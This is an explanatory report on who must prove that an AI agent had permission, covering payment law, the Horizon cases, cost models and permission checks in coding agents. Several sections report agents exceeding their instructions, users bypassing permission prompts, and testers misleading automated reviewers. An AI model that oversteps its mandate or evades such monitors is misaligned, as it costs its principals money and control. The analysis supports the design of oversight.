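The card networks promise customers more than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorized payments. A Mastercard spokesperson told Payments Dive that customers should expect the same fraud protection and dispute resolution whether a person or an AI agent pays. That promise may not help if the network classes the agent's overspending as authorized. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may pay through newer systems, such as stablecoins, that lack these protections.

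### The European rule

Better Regulation's *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* gives the equivalent rule in the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). When a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, for example with a PIN. It must also prove that it accurately recorded the payment and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical breakdown or other fault affected the payment.

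Even if the bank meets all these requirements, the recorded use of a card or banking app does not necessarily prove, under the same article, that the customer authorized the payment. Because of the word "necessarily", a judge can still find the record convincing alongside other evidence, but the bank cannot insist that a correct PIN alone proves authorization. Britain has kept this rule in its own regulations.

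The EU is replacing PSD2's payment rules with a regulation that would require more proof from banks. Under the April 2026 compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a bank must prove that the customer authorized the payment, whereas PSD2 requires proof that it was authenticated. Strong customer authentication, which combines at least two checks such as a password and a phone, may not be enough. The bank must also ask the customer what happened before it decides, and it cannot treat silence alone as proof of authorization.

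On October 29, 2026, the Council adopted its position on the regulation by 27 votes to 0. Parliament still has to hold its second reading, as Berryman explained in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), so the regulation is not yet law. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news agency report, gives 18 to 21 months between publication and application. PSD2 will therefore probably govern disputed payments until at least the middle of 2028.

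### One disputed purchase

Suppose the furniture maker's workshop manager uses a shopping agent at home. The manager gives it debit-card details and asks it to buy a washing machine for no more than 500 dollars or euros. The agent pays a genuine shop 800. The bank's records show the card, the shop, the time and the amount, but the limit was recorded only in the manager's conversation with the agent, and the company that runs the agent has deleted that conversation. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

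To dispute the payment, the manager could deny using an agent and blame a thief, or could admit using the agent but insist on the limit of 500.

| Rule | What the bank must prove | Manager blames a thief, and doubt remains | Manager admits using the agent, and doubt remains about the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Electronic Fund Transfer Act | The manager authorized the transfer | Bank pays, apart from any share the Act leaves with the manager | Manager probably pays, because the manager supplied the card details |
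| PSD2, Article 72 | The payment was authenticated and no fault affected it; the record may not prove consent | Bank probably pays most or all of it | Unsettled; depends on what the manager and the bank agreed would count as consent |
| Proposed EU regulation | The manager authorized the payment | Bank probably pays most or all of it | Bank has the weaker case, if consent was limited to 500 |

The bank has a reasonable chance of resolving the first dispute from records. It can check which device the buyer used and where the shop delivered the washing machine. Delivery to the manager's home would make it unlikely that a thief bought it. The same records would not help resolve the dispute over the limit, since the manager and the bank agree that the agent bought the machine.

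Under American law, the missing conversation largely doesn't matter, because the limit is irrelevant once the manager has handed over the card details. Under the proposed EU regulation, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and a third party acting without that consent cannot authorize it. The text leaves open whether an AI agent counts as a third party or as the manager's own tool. If the manager and the bank agreed that a confirmation in the banking app counts as consent, a confirmation showing 800 would also help the bank considerably.

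The bank may well have such a confirmation. Berryman argues in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (2026) that, under the Council's text, a customer's AI agent cannot avoid strong authentication by classing its purchase as one the shop initiated. The manager would usually have to approve the payment through the bank, outside the agent's window. The regulation would also let the manager set a spending limit with the bank, which would then have to refuse any payment above it. If the manager had set that limit at 500, the bank would have held the missing record and been required to stop the purchase.

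The proposal deals more directly with payment initiation services, companies that start payments from a customer's account at the customer's request. The bank is not allowed to check the consent the customer gave such a company. If the customer disputes a payment, the bank normally refunds it by the end of the next business day, and the company must then reimburse the bank unless it proves that the payment was authorized within its part of the process. A shopping agent's provider would carry this burden only if it offered such a service, and entering card details at a shop's checkout may not count as one.

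The EU proposal gives consumers a refund if a criminal impersonating their bank manipulates them into paying. It is unclear whether the refund would apply if the criminal deceives only the agent, since the consumer may never have seen the message. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on December 2, 2026, argues that regulation has yet to catch up with this risk. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that would cover agents' identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

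### The Horizon prosecutions

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local branches for Britain's Post Office. From the late 1990s they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed more money than a branch held, the Post Office treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt and often as evidence of a crime.

More than 900 sub-postmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The law firm counts 90 convictions in the eleven years before that, so the average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. The Post Office could see this increase, while a defendant usually saw only the accounts of one branch.

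Suppose Horizon showed that a branch should hold £25,000, but an auditor counted £17,000. The printout would look the same whether the sub-postmaster had taken £8,000 or a software fault had added £8,000 to the expected total.

The prosecution had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, as in any English criminal trial, but the courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. The sub-postmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, which would mostly have been in error reports and technical records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Without that evidence, the court could treat the £25,000 figure as correct and look for an explanation in the defendant's conduct.

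When a customer disputes a bank's record of a payment, Article 72 requires the bank to prove that no technical fault affected the payment, whereas the sub-postmasters had to find the fault themselves.

The High Court examined Horizon in 2019, in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and more than 500 others. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs could make a branch appear to have lost money and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly or disclose what it knew about the system's problems. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024.

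Courts still presume that computers work properly. Before 2000, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could use its records. New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) dates the present presumption from 2000. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms. It also points to a fault in the courts' own computer system that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

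In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a twelve-week call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The government worried that making prosecutors prove that every device worked would slow cases down. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports that the government was considering whether to distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software generates. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, replied that prosecutors and software developers should have to establish that a system is reliable. As of December 2026, the law does not appear to have changed.

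A distinction like that would matter for AI agents. The furniture maker's email to the retail chain is an ordinary message, which a court can compare with the chain's copy. But software generated the entry in the agent's log recording the sales manager's approval, so a court that presumed the software worked would be assuming much of what the contractor has to prove.

### A penalty for withholding evidence

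The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) offers another response to a defendant who controls the records. It treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Suppose an AI agent on someone's home computer deletes years of family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. The owner would first have to present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the empty folder and the instruction to the agent. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets.

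If the developer failed to comply, the court would presume that the agent was defective. The directive also requires this presumption if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. In technically complex cases, a court must presume a defect, its causal link to the damage, or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove them. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

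The penalty for nondisclosure leaves the burden of proof on the owner until the developer withholds evidence. It would have suited the sub-postmasters' cases well, since the Post Office and Fujitsu had records that the sub-postmasters needed. But it applies only to evidence the developer has, so a developer that never recorded what its agent did would have little to disclose. The owner would then have to rely on another presumption or on a separate duty to keep records. The directive would not cover the overpriced washing machine or the furniture maker's lost $6,000.

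### Who controls the records

It is usually better to put the burden of proof on the party that controls the records, but the Horizon cases show that this is not enough if a court accepts those records as conclusive. The prosecution had the burden of persuasion in those cases, but the courts presumed that Horizon worked, so the prosecution could rely on its figures without proving that it did.

Even a duty to prove that the computer worked might have achieved little. Before 2000, prosecutors could use a certificate from someone responsible for running the computer to prove this. If a court had accepted such a certificate from Fujitsu without examining the error reports, the sub-postmasters would have been hardly better off. The court needed evidence that could have exposed a mistake, as would a court given an agent's incomplete log.

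Payment disputes are a harder test because different companies hold different records. A bank is well placed to prove that someone used a card and that its own computers worked, but not that the manager allowed an agent to spend 800, when the company running the agent deleted the instruction. Making the bank refund the manager protects the manager but puts the loss on a company that could not have kept the missing instruction. At the panel PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear losses when their software exceeds its instructions. That would put the loss on the company best able to preserve the instruction.

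Sometimes only the customer might have the record, as when the manager ran the agent on a home computer and set the limit in a conversation stored there. The proposed EU regulation would still require the bank to prove authorization and would not let it infer consent from the manager's silence. A manager who had agreed to the purchase and later regretted it could delete the conversation and claim that the limit had been 500. In that case, it would be fairer to require the manager to produce the instruction, or explain its absence, before the bank had to prove that the instruction covered the purchase.

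## When putting the burden on the agent helps

Whether to reverse the burden of proof depends partly on cost. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, Hay and Spier (1997) derived a formula for assigning the burden to minimize the cost of lawsuits. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production.

### Which side can prove it more cheaply

In Hay and Spier's basic model, both parties know what the evidence shows and either can present it. The party with the burden presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other party presents nothing. If the furniture maker has the burden, it therefore spends money on proof only when the email lacked permission. If the contractor has the burden, it spends money only when the email had permission. To minimize the expected cost, a court should put the burden on the furniture maker if

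*P*(no permission) × maker's cost of proof < *P*(permission) × contractor's cost of proof

Suppose 90% of disputed emails had permission. The furniture maker would have to spend $600 searching messages and questioning staff to show that permission was missing, while the contractor could retrieve a grant for $5. The expected cost per dispute is 0.1 × $600 = $60 with the burden on the maker and 0.9 × $5 = $4.50 with the burden on the contractor. Reversing the burden saves money here only because the contractor can retrieve a record cheaply. If it had no stored grants and also needed $600 to prove its case, the expected cost with the burden on the contractor would be $540, and the burden should stay with the maker.

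Hay and Spier explain several ordinary legal rules this way. A defendant who claims to have paid a debt must prove it, because producing a receipt is easy. A defendant who claims that an earlier settlement released it must produce the written release, since otherwise the plaintiff would have to prove there was no settlement. A grant gives an AI agent's deployer a similar document to produce.

Who should bear the burden also depends on how strongly the known facts suggest a violation. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, 90% of people obey the law and proof costs the plaintiff 50% more than the defendant. The plaintiff should still bear the burden unless the known facts are more than six times as likely after a violation as after lawful conduct. A surgical instrument left inside a patient could easily meet that test, while an unsuccessful operation might not. If an AI agent sends an email,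 a confidential attachment is more suspicious than a catalogue, but perhaps not enough to meet the test.

The model assumes that the evidence settles the question, so it does not apply well when someone has lost the relevant records. Under its assumptions, and with an efficient legal standard, the burden of proof also has no effect on how careful people are. Sanchirico's result in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) is less favourable to reversal: when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, that party has the strongest incentive to be careful if the other party bears the burden. By that reasoning, the contractor would be most careful if the furniture maker had to prove the breach. This is a good reason to doubt that reversing the burden in court would make deployers more careful. It matters less for a service that checks an order in advance, because the service can refuse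 the order whatever the deployer's incentives are.

### What each mistake costs

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) asks how strong the evidence against someone should be before a court holds them liable. American civil courts usually ask whether the claim is more likely true than not. Kaplow compares this with medicine, where it would be absurd to operate whenever the chance of disease exceeded 50%, without considering how much surgery would help a sick patient or harm a healthy one.

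If courts require less evidence, they deter more harmful acts but also discourage harmless ones, because people fear being held liable by mistake. Kaplow calls the second effect chilling. A contractor that expected to lose whenever a record went missing might stop offering email agents, including to customers who would have been happy with them.

Kaplow separately considers decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or approve a merger. Refusing an act loses any benefit it would have brought, and prevents harm only if the act is harmful. The best rule depends on how many harmful and harmless acts people propose, how well the evidence distinguishes them, and how much is at stake. A purchasing service that decides whether to place an agent's order faces the same choice as a licensing authority.

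### A test for one kind of action

The following test is an original simplification that neither Kaplow nor Hay and Spier proposed. It reduces Kaplow's comparison to six quantities, including the cost of the check itself. Demanding proof before an action pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C* + *k*

- *p* is the share of attempted actions that fall outside the mandate.
- *d* is the share of those actions that the demand for proof stops.
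- *L* is the average loss from one such action, after subtracting anything the principal gains from it.
- *f* is the share of authorized actions that the check wrongly refuses.
- *C* is the average cost of a wrongful refusal.
- *k* is the cost of one check.

The left side is the average loss prevented per attempted action, and the right side is the average cost of demanding proof. The table applies the test to two kinds of action, using invented figures.

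| | External transfer of money | Reading a file |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| *d* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *L* | $5,000 | $1 |
| *f* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| *C* | $20 | $2 |
| *k* | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Loss prevented per action | $80 | $0.016 |
| Cost of demanding proof per action | $1.08 | $0.108 |

Of 1,000 attempted transfers, 20 would be outside the mandate, and the check would stop 16 of them, saving $80,000. It would also wrongly refuse 49 authorized transfers, which would cost $980, and running the checks would cost $100. For 1,000 file reads, the same kind of check would save $16 and cost $108.

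However, "reading a file" is a broad category. With the other figures unchanged, checking is worthwhile once the average loss exceeds $6.75. So the contractor might let its agent open the catalogue freely but require a grant for the confidential price schedule.

The result for files also depends on how often agents exceed their mandates. Zhang and colleagues found breaches in 19.2% of runs, but their tasks were designed to tempt the agents. If *p* were that high, checking each file read would cost about 9 cents and prevent about 15 cents of loss. The rate is probably much too high for ordinary file reads, because it is per run rather than per action.

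If the only proof is the agent's own account, an agent that has misread its instructions will report that it has permission, and the check will accept the report. *d* is then close to zero, and so is the benefit, even for a $5,000 transfer. The check would rarely refuse an authorized transfer either, so its main cost would be the ten cents spent on each check.

An independent check on large transfers can be worth having even if it misses most of the unauthorized ones. With the figures in the table, it is worth having if it stops more than about 1.1% of them.

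### How carefully people read requests

*d* depends heavily on who does the checking. The best evidence about human checkers comes from coding agents, which have often asked developers for permission before running a command or changing a file.

Users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone does not show that they are careless, because careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

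A better measure comes from a study Anthropic commissioned, in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

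The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also used the study to support an automated alternative that it sells. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar habit in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. They would not learn from reading the finished code that the agent had opened a file of passwords along the way.

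In a survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved agents' actions without close review more often than developers who did not. The survey cannot show why, but people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests.

Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. It attributed 80 of them partly to users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 partly to requests that did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

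For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. Software that learned from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's habit as standing permission.

### What coding-agent developers changed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by asking people less often. Anthropic announced its version on March 24 in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The feature passes risky actions to a second model, which allows or blocks them. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature that OpenAI released in April for its coding agent, Codex.

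Many users had already found ways to avoid the requests, and even a strict check has a *d* of zero once people switch it off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything.

Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can act without asking. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of automated review with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and asked the user after the other 3. Before automated review, it would have interrupted the user 720 times.

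The reviewing model in Claude Code starts from a presumption close to quo warranto's. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized unless the user's messages show otherwise. It reads those messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, since a persuasive explanation could lead it to approve something it should block.

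Anthropic measured rough counterparts of *f* and *d* for this reviewer. A fast first filter blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted. When the model reasoned further about the actions the filter flagged, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the real cases. The next table uses these rates in the test and leaves the other figures, which are invented, unchanged.

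| | Fast filter alone | Filter followed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer: loss prevented | $93.40 | $83.00 |
| Transfer: cost of demanding proof | $1.77 | $0.18 |
| File read: loss prevented | $0.019 | $0.017 |
| File read: cost of demanding proof | $0.177 | $0.018 |

For large transfers, the fast filter is the better choice even though it wrongly refuses about 21 times as many authorized ones as the more lenient reviewer. For file reads, the reviewer saves almost as much as it costs, while the fast filter saves far less than it costs. A single level of strictness would therefore work badly for one of the two. The dollar figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured these rates on coding work and 52 cases is a small sample.

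In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook a vague or unrelated instruction for consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

In the study of paid testers, automated review blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than people did. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers have misled OpenAI's automated reviewer, and that it doesn't check actions inside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to stay attentive.

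### When to ask for proof

A deployer can require proof before every action, once for a batch of actions, only for actions above a risk threshold, or only when someone objects afterwards.

| When the agent must show permission | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | Rare actions that are costly or hard to undo | People stop reading the requests if there are many |
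| Once for a batch | Many similar actions under a common limit | The batch may include something nobody considered |
| Above a threshold | Mixed work with a few dangerous actions | Small actions can add up to a large one |
| After a challenge | Cheap or reversible actions with good records | Proof comes too late to stop the action |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared versions of the first three. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of travel and errands. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

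| | Person approved every action | Model allowed some actions and referred the rest | Person set standing rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Actions beyond the task blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules could have settled most questions in advance, but participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they usually agreed. Participants approved 133 of the 148 extra actions that went ahead under standing rules. In the group with automated review, the model referred all seven extra actions to participants, who approved 46% of them.

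These results are less damning than they look. A traveller who agrees to buy a lounge pass has extended the agent's mandate, so the approval may not be a mistake. Nobody was spending real money. Yan also added some people to the standing-rules group later, without random assignment. The difference between that group and the automated-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

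Requiring proof before every action works well when a computer does the checking, because computers don't get tired. If the workshop manager has to approve everything, reviewing harmless requests makes them less likely to catch a bad one that matters. At the rates for Anthropic's testers, approval would prevent an average of $17 in losses per $5,000 transfer early in a session, but only $5 after fifty requests.

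Approving actions in batches reduces the number of requests. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes letting users approve either a single action or that type of action for the whole session. The workshop's $1,000 monthly grant is also a batch approval. People may consider a batch more carefully than a single command, since Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. But they may reject plans for reasons other than permission, such as a poor technical choice.

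Coding agents now mostly use thresholds. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says Codex needs a review to edit files outside its permitted folders or visit a new website, but not for routine work in the sandbox. Anthropic lets its agent edit a project's files without a review because developers can see and undo the changes. A threshold based only on price would not protect the furniture maker, since opening the price schedule costs nothing. It would also let an agent make ten $500 payments instead of one $5,000 payment, unless the system kept a running total. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unresolved problems in agent authorization.

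Requiring proof after a challenge is the cheapest arrangement, because the deployer has to find evidence only when someone asks for it. Suppose people question two of every 1,000 file reads, and each answer costs $10 in staff time. The answers cost $20, compared with $108 for checking every read in advance. The deployer still has to keep independent records of all 1,000 reads, since it cannot know which two people will question.

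The contractor could combine these methods. A batch grant could cover emailing the catalogue to shops, but the agent would need separate proof before sending anything confidential. For ordinary file reads, it could keep records and wait for a challenge.

### Room for discretion

An agent is useful partly because it can handle things its user did not foresee. If a workshop's usual varnish is out of stock, the manager may want the agent to choose a similar one without asking. Employers often give people this kind of freedom.

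Shajari (2026) points out in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that employers also rely on restraints that do not all carry over to software. Employees answer to supervisors, have professional obligations and want to protect their careers, and they may hold back from something the rules allow because it seems wrong in the circumstances. One restraint that software can reproduce is the need for a second person's approval.

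A mandate can still leave the agent plenty of choice. The $1,000 grant lets it decide which varnish to buy, when to order and which of the two suppliers to use. The agent has to show only that the order is within the grant's limits. Clear limits may also make people willing to delegate more. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

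The objection is much stronger in an emergency. Suppose a saw breaks on a Saturday and the only shop with the part is not on the approved list. Wrongly refusing a payment could then cost $2,000 in lost work instead of $20. If the other figures for transfers stayed the same, demanding proof would cost $98.10 per transfer and prevent only $80 of loss. The furniture maker would need a way to reach someone who could widen the grant quickly, or a small emergency allowance that the agent could use without asking.

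### Proof as a formality

A demand for proof can also become a formality. The testers who approved dangerous commands produced records of consent that would look proper in a later dispute. A manager in a hurry could cause the same problem by giving an agent permission to buy anything from anyone. The checks would then stop almost nothing, because the agent really would have permission for whatever it bought.

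Even a tired person's approval can be worth requiring if enough money is at stake. If people catch 13.6% of unauthorized transfers, requiring their approval prevents an average of $13.60 in losses per $5,000 transfer, compared with the $1.08 in the table. If the average loss were $100, it would prevent only 27 cents. A person's time also costs more than the ten cents assumed for a check, so routine approval of small payments is even harder to justify.

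Deployers could measure how well their checks work by occasionally inserting a harmless request that is clearly outside the mandate and recording how often the check stops it, much as Anthropic's study did. A furniture maker choosing a contractor would learn more from that figure than from a promise that a person approves every payment.

### Keeping rivals out

The party demanding proof may want the other side to fail, as the Crown did in the charter cases of the 1680s. An online marketplace with its own shopping agent would have a similar motive to refuse its rivals' agents.

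Hay and Spier point out that a defendant who bears the burden of proof will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its case, so a plaintiff without a good claim may sue in the hope of a settlement. Suppose a marketplace can question a rival's purchase for $1, and the rival must spend $200 to answer. A hundred questions would cost the marketplace $100 and the rival $20,000, even if every purchase was authorized.

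The cost test does not prevent this, because it counts a wrongful refusal as a cost, and a marketplace that wins the sale after refusing a rival's agent gains from the refusal. Making proof cheap helps, since demanding a standard token that a computer can check for ten cents does little to harass anyone. The marketplace could still refuse to recognize the authorization server that issued the token, or ask for a certificate that only its own agent has.

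A rule against such conduct could require a marketplace to accept the same proof from every agent, including its own, and to give a reason for each refusal. When answering a demand would take human work, the challenger could first have to show some reason for suspicion, as California requires of private people who seek leave to sue. This requirement would slow some genuine complaints, so it suits challenges after the event better than checks before a payment.

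### Authorized actions that still cause harm

An action can be within a valid mandate and still be unwise. If the workshop manager is tricked into approving a transfer to a fraudster, the grant will match the payment. The cost test leaves out this loss because *p* counts only actions outside the mandate. A company that relied on the test alone could stop most unauthorized payments and still lose a lot of money through authorized ones.

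Permission can also outlast the conditions that made it sensible. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owner tested and authorized for normal markets. A severe disruption may make that testing irrelevant, even though the agent and its credentials haven't changed. Shajari's proposed system would then reduce the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval, or limit it to making recommendations. Shajari has tried the system only with a simulated broker, and someone must decide in advance which conditions matter.

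Checking for harm requires different evidence from checking for permission. To detect the fraudulent transfer, the bank would need information about the receiving account, such as whether other customers had reported it, rather than a better record of the manager's approval.
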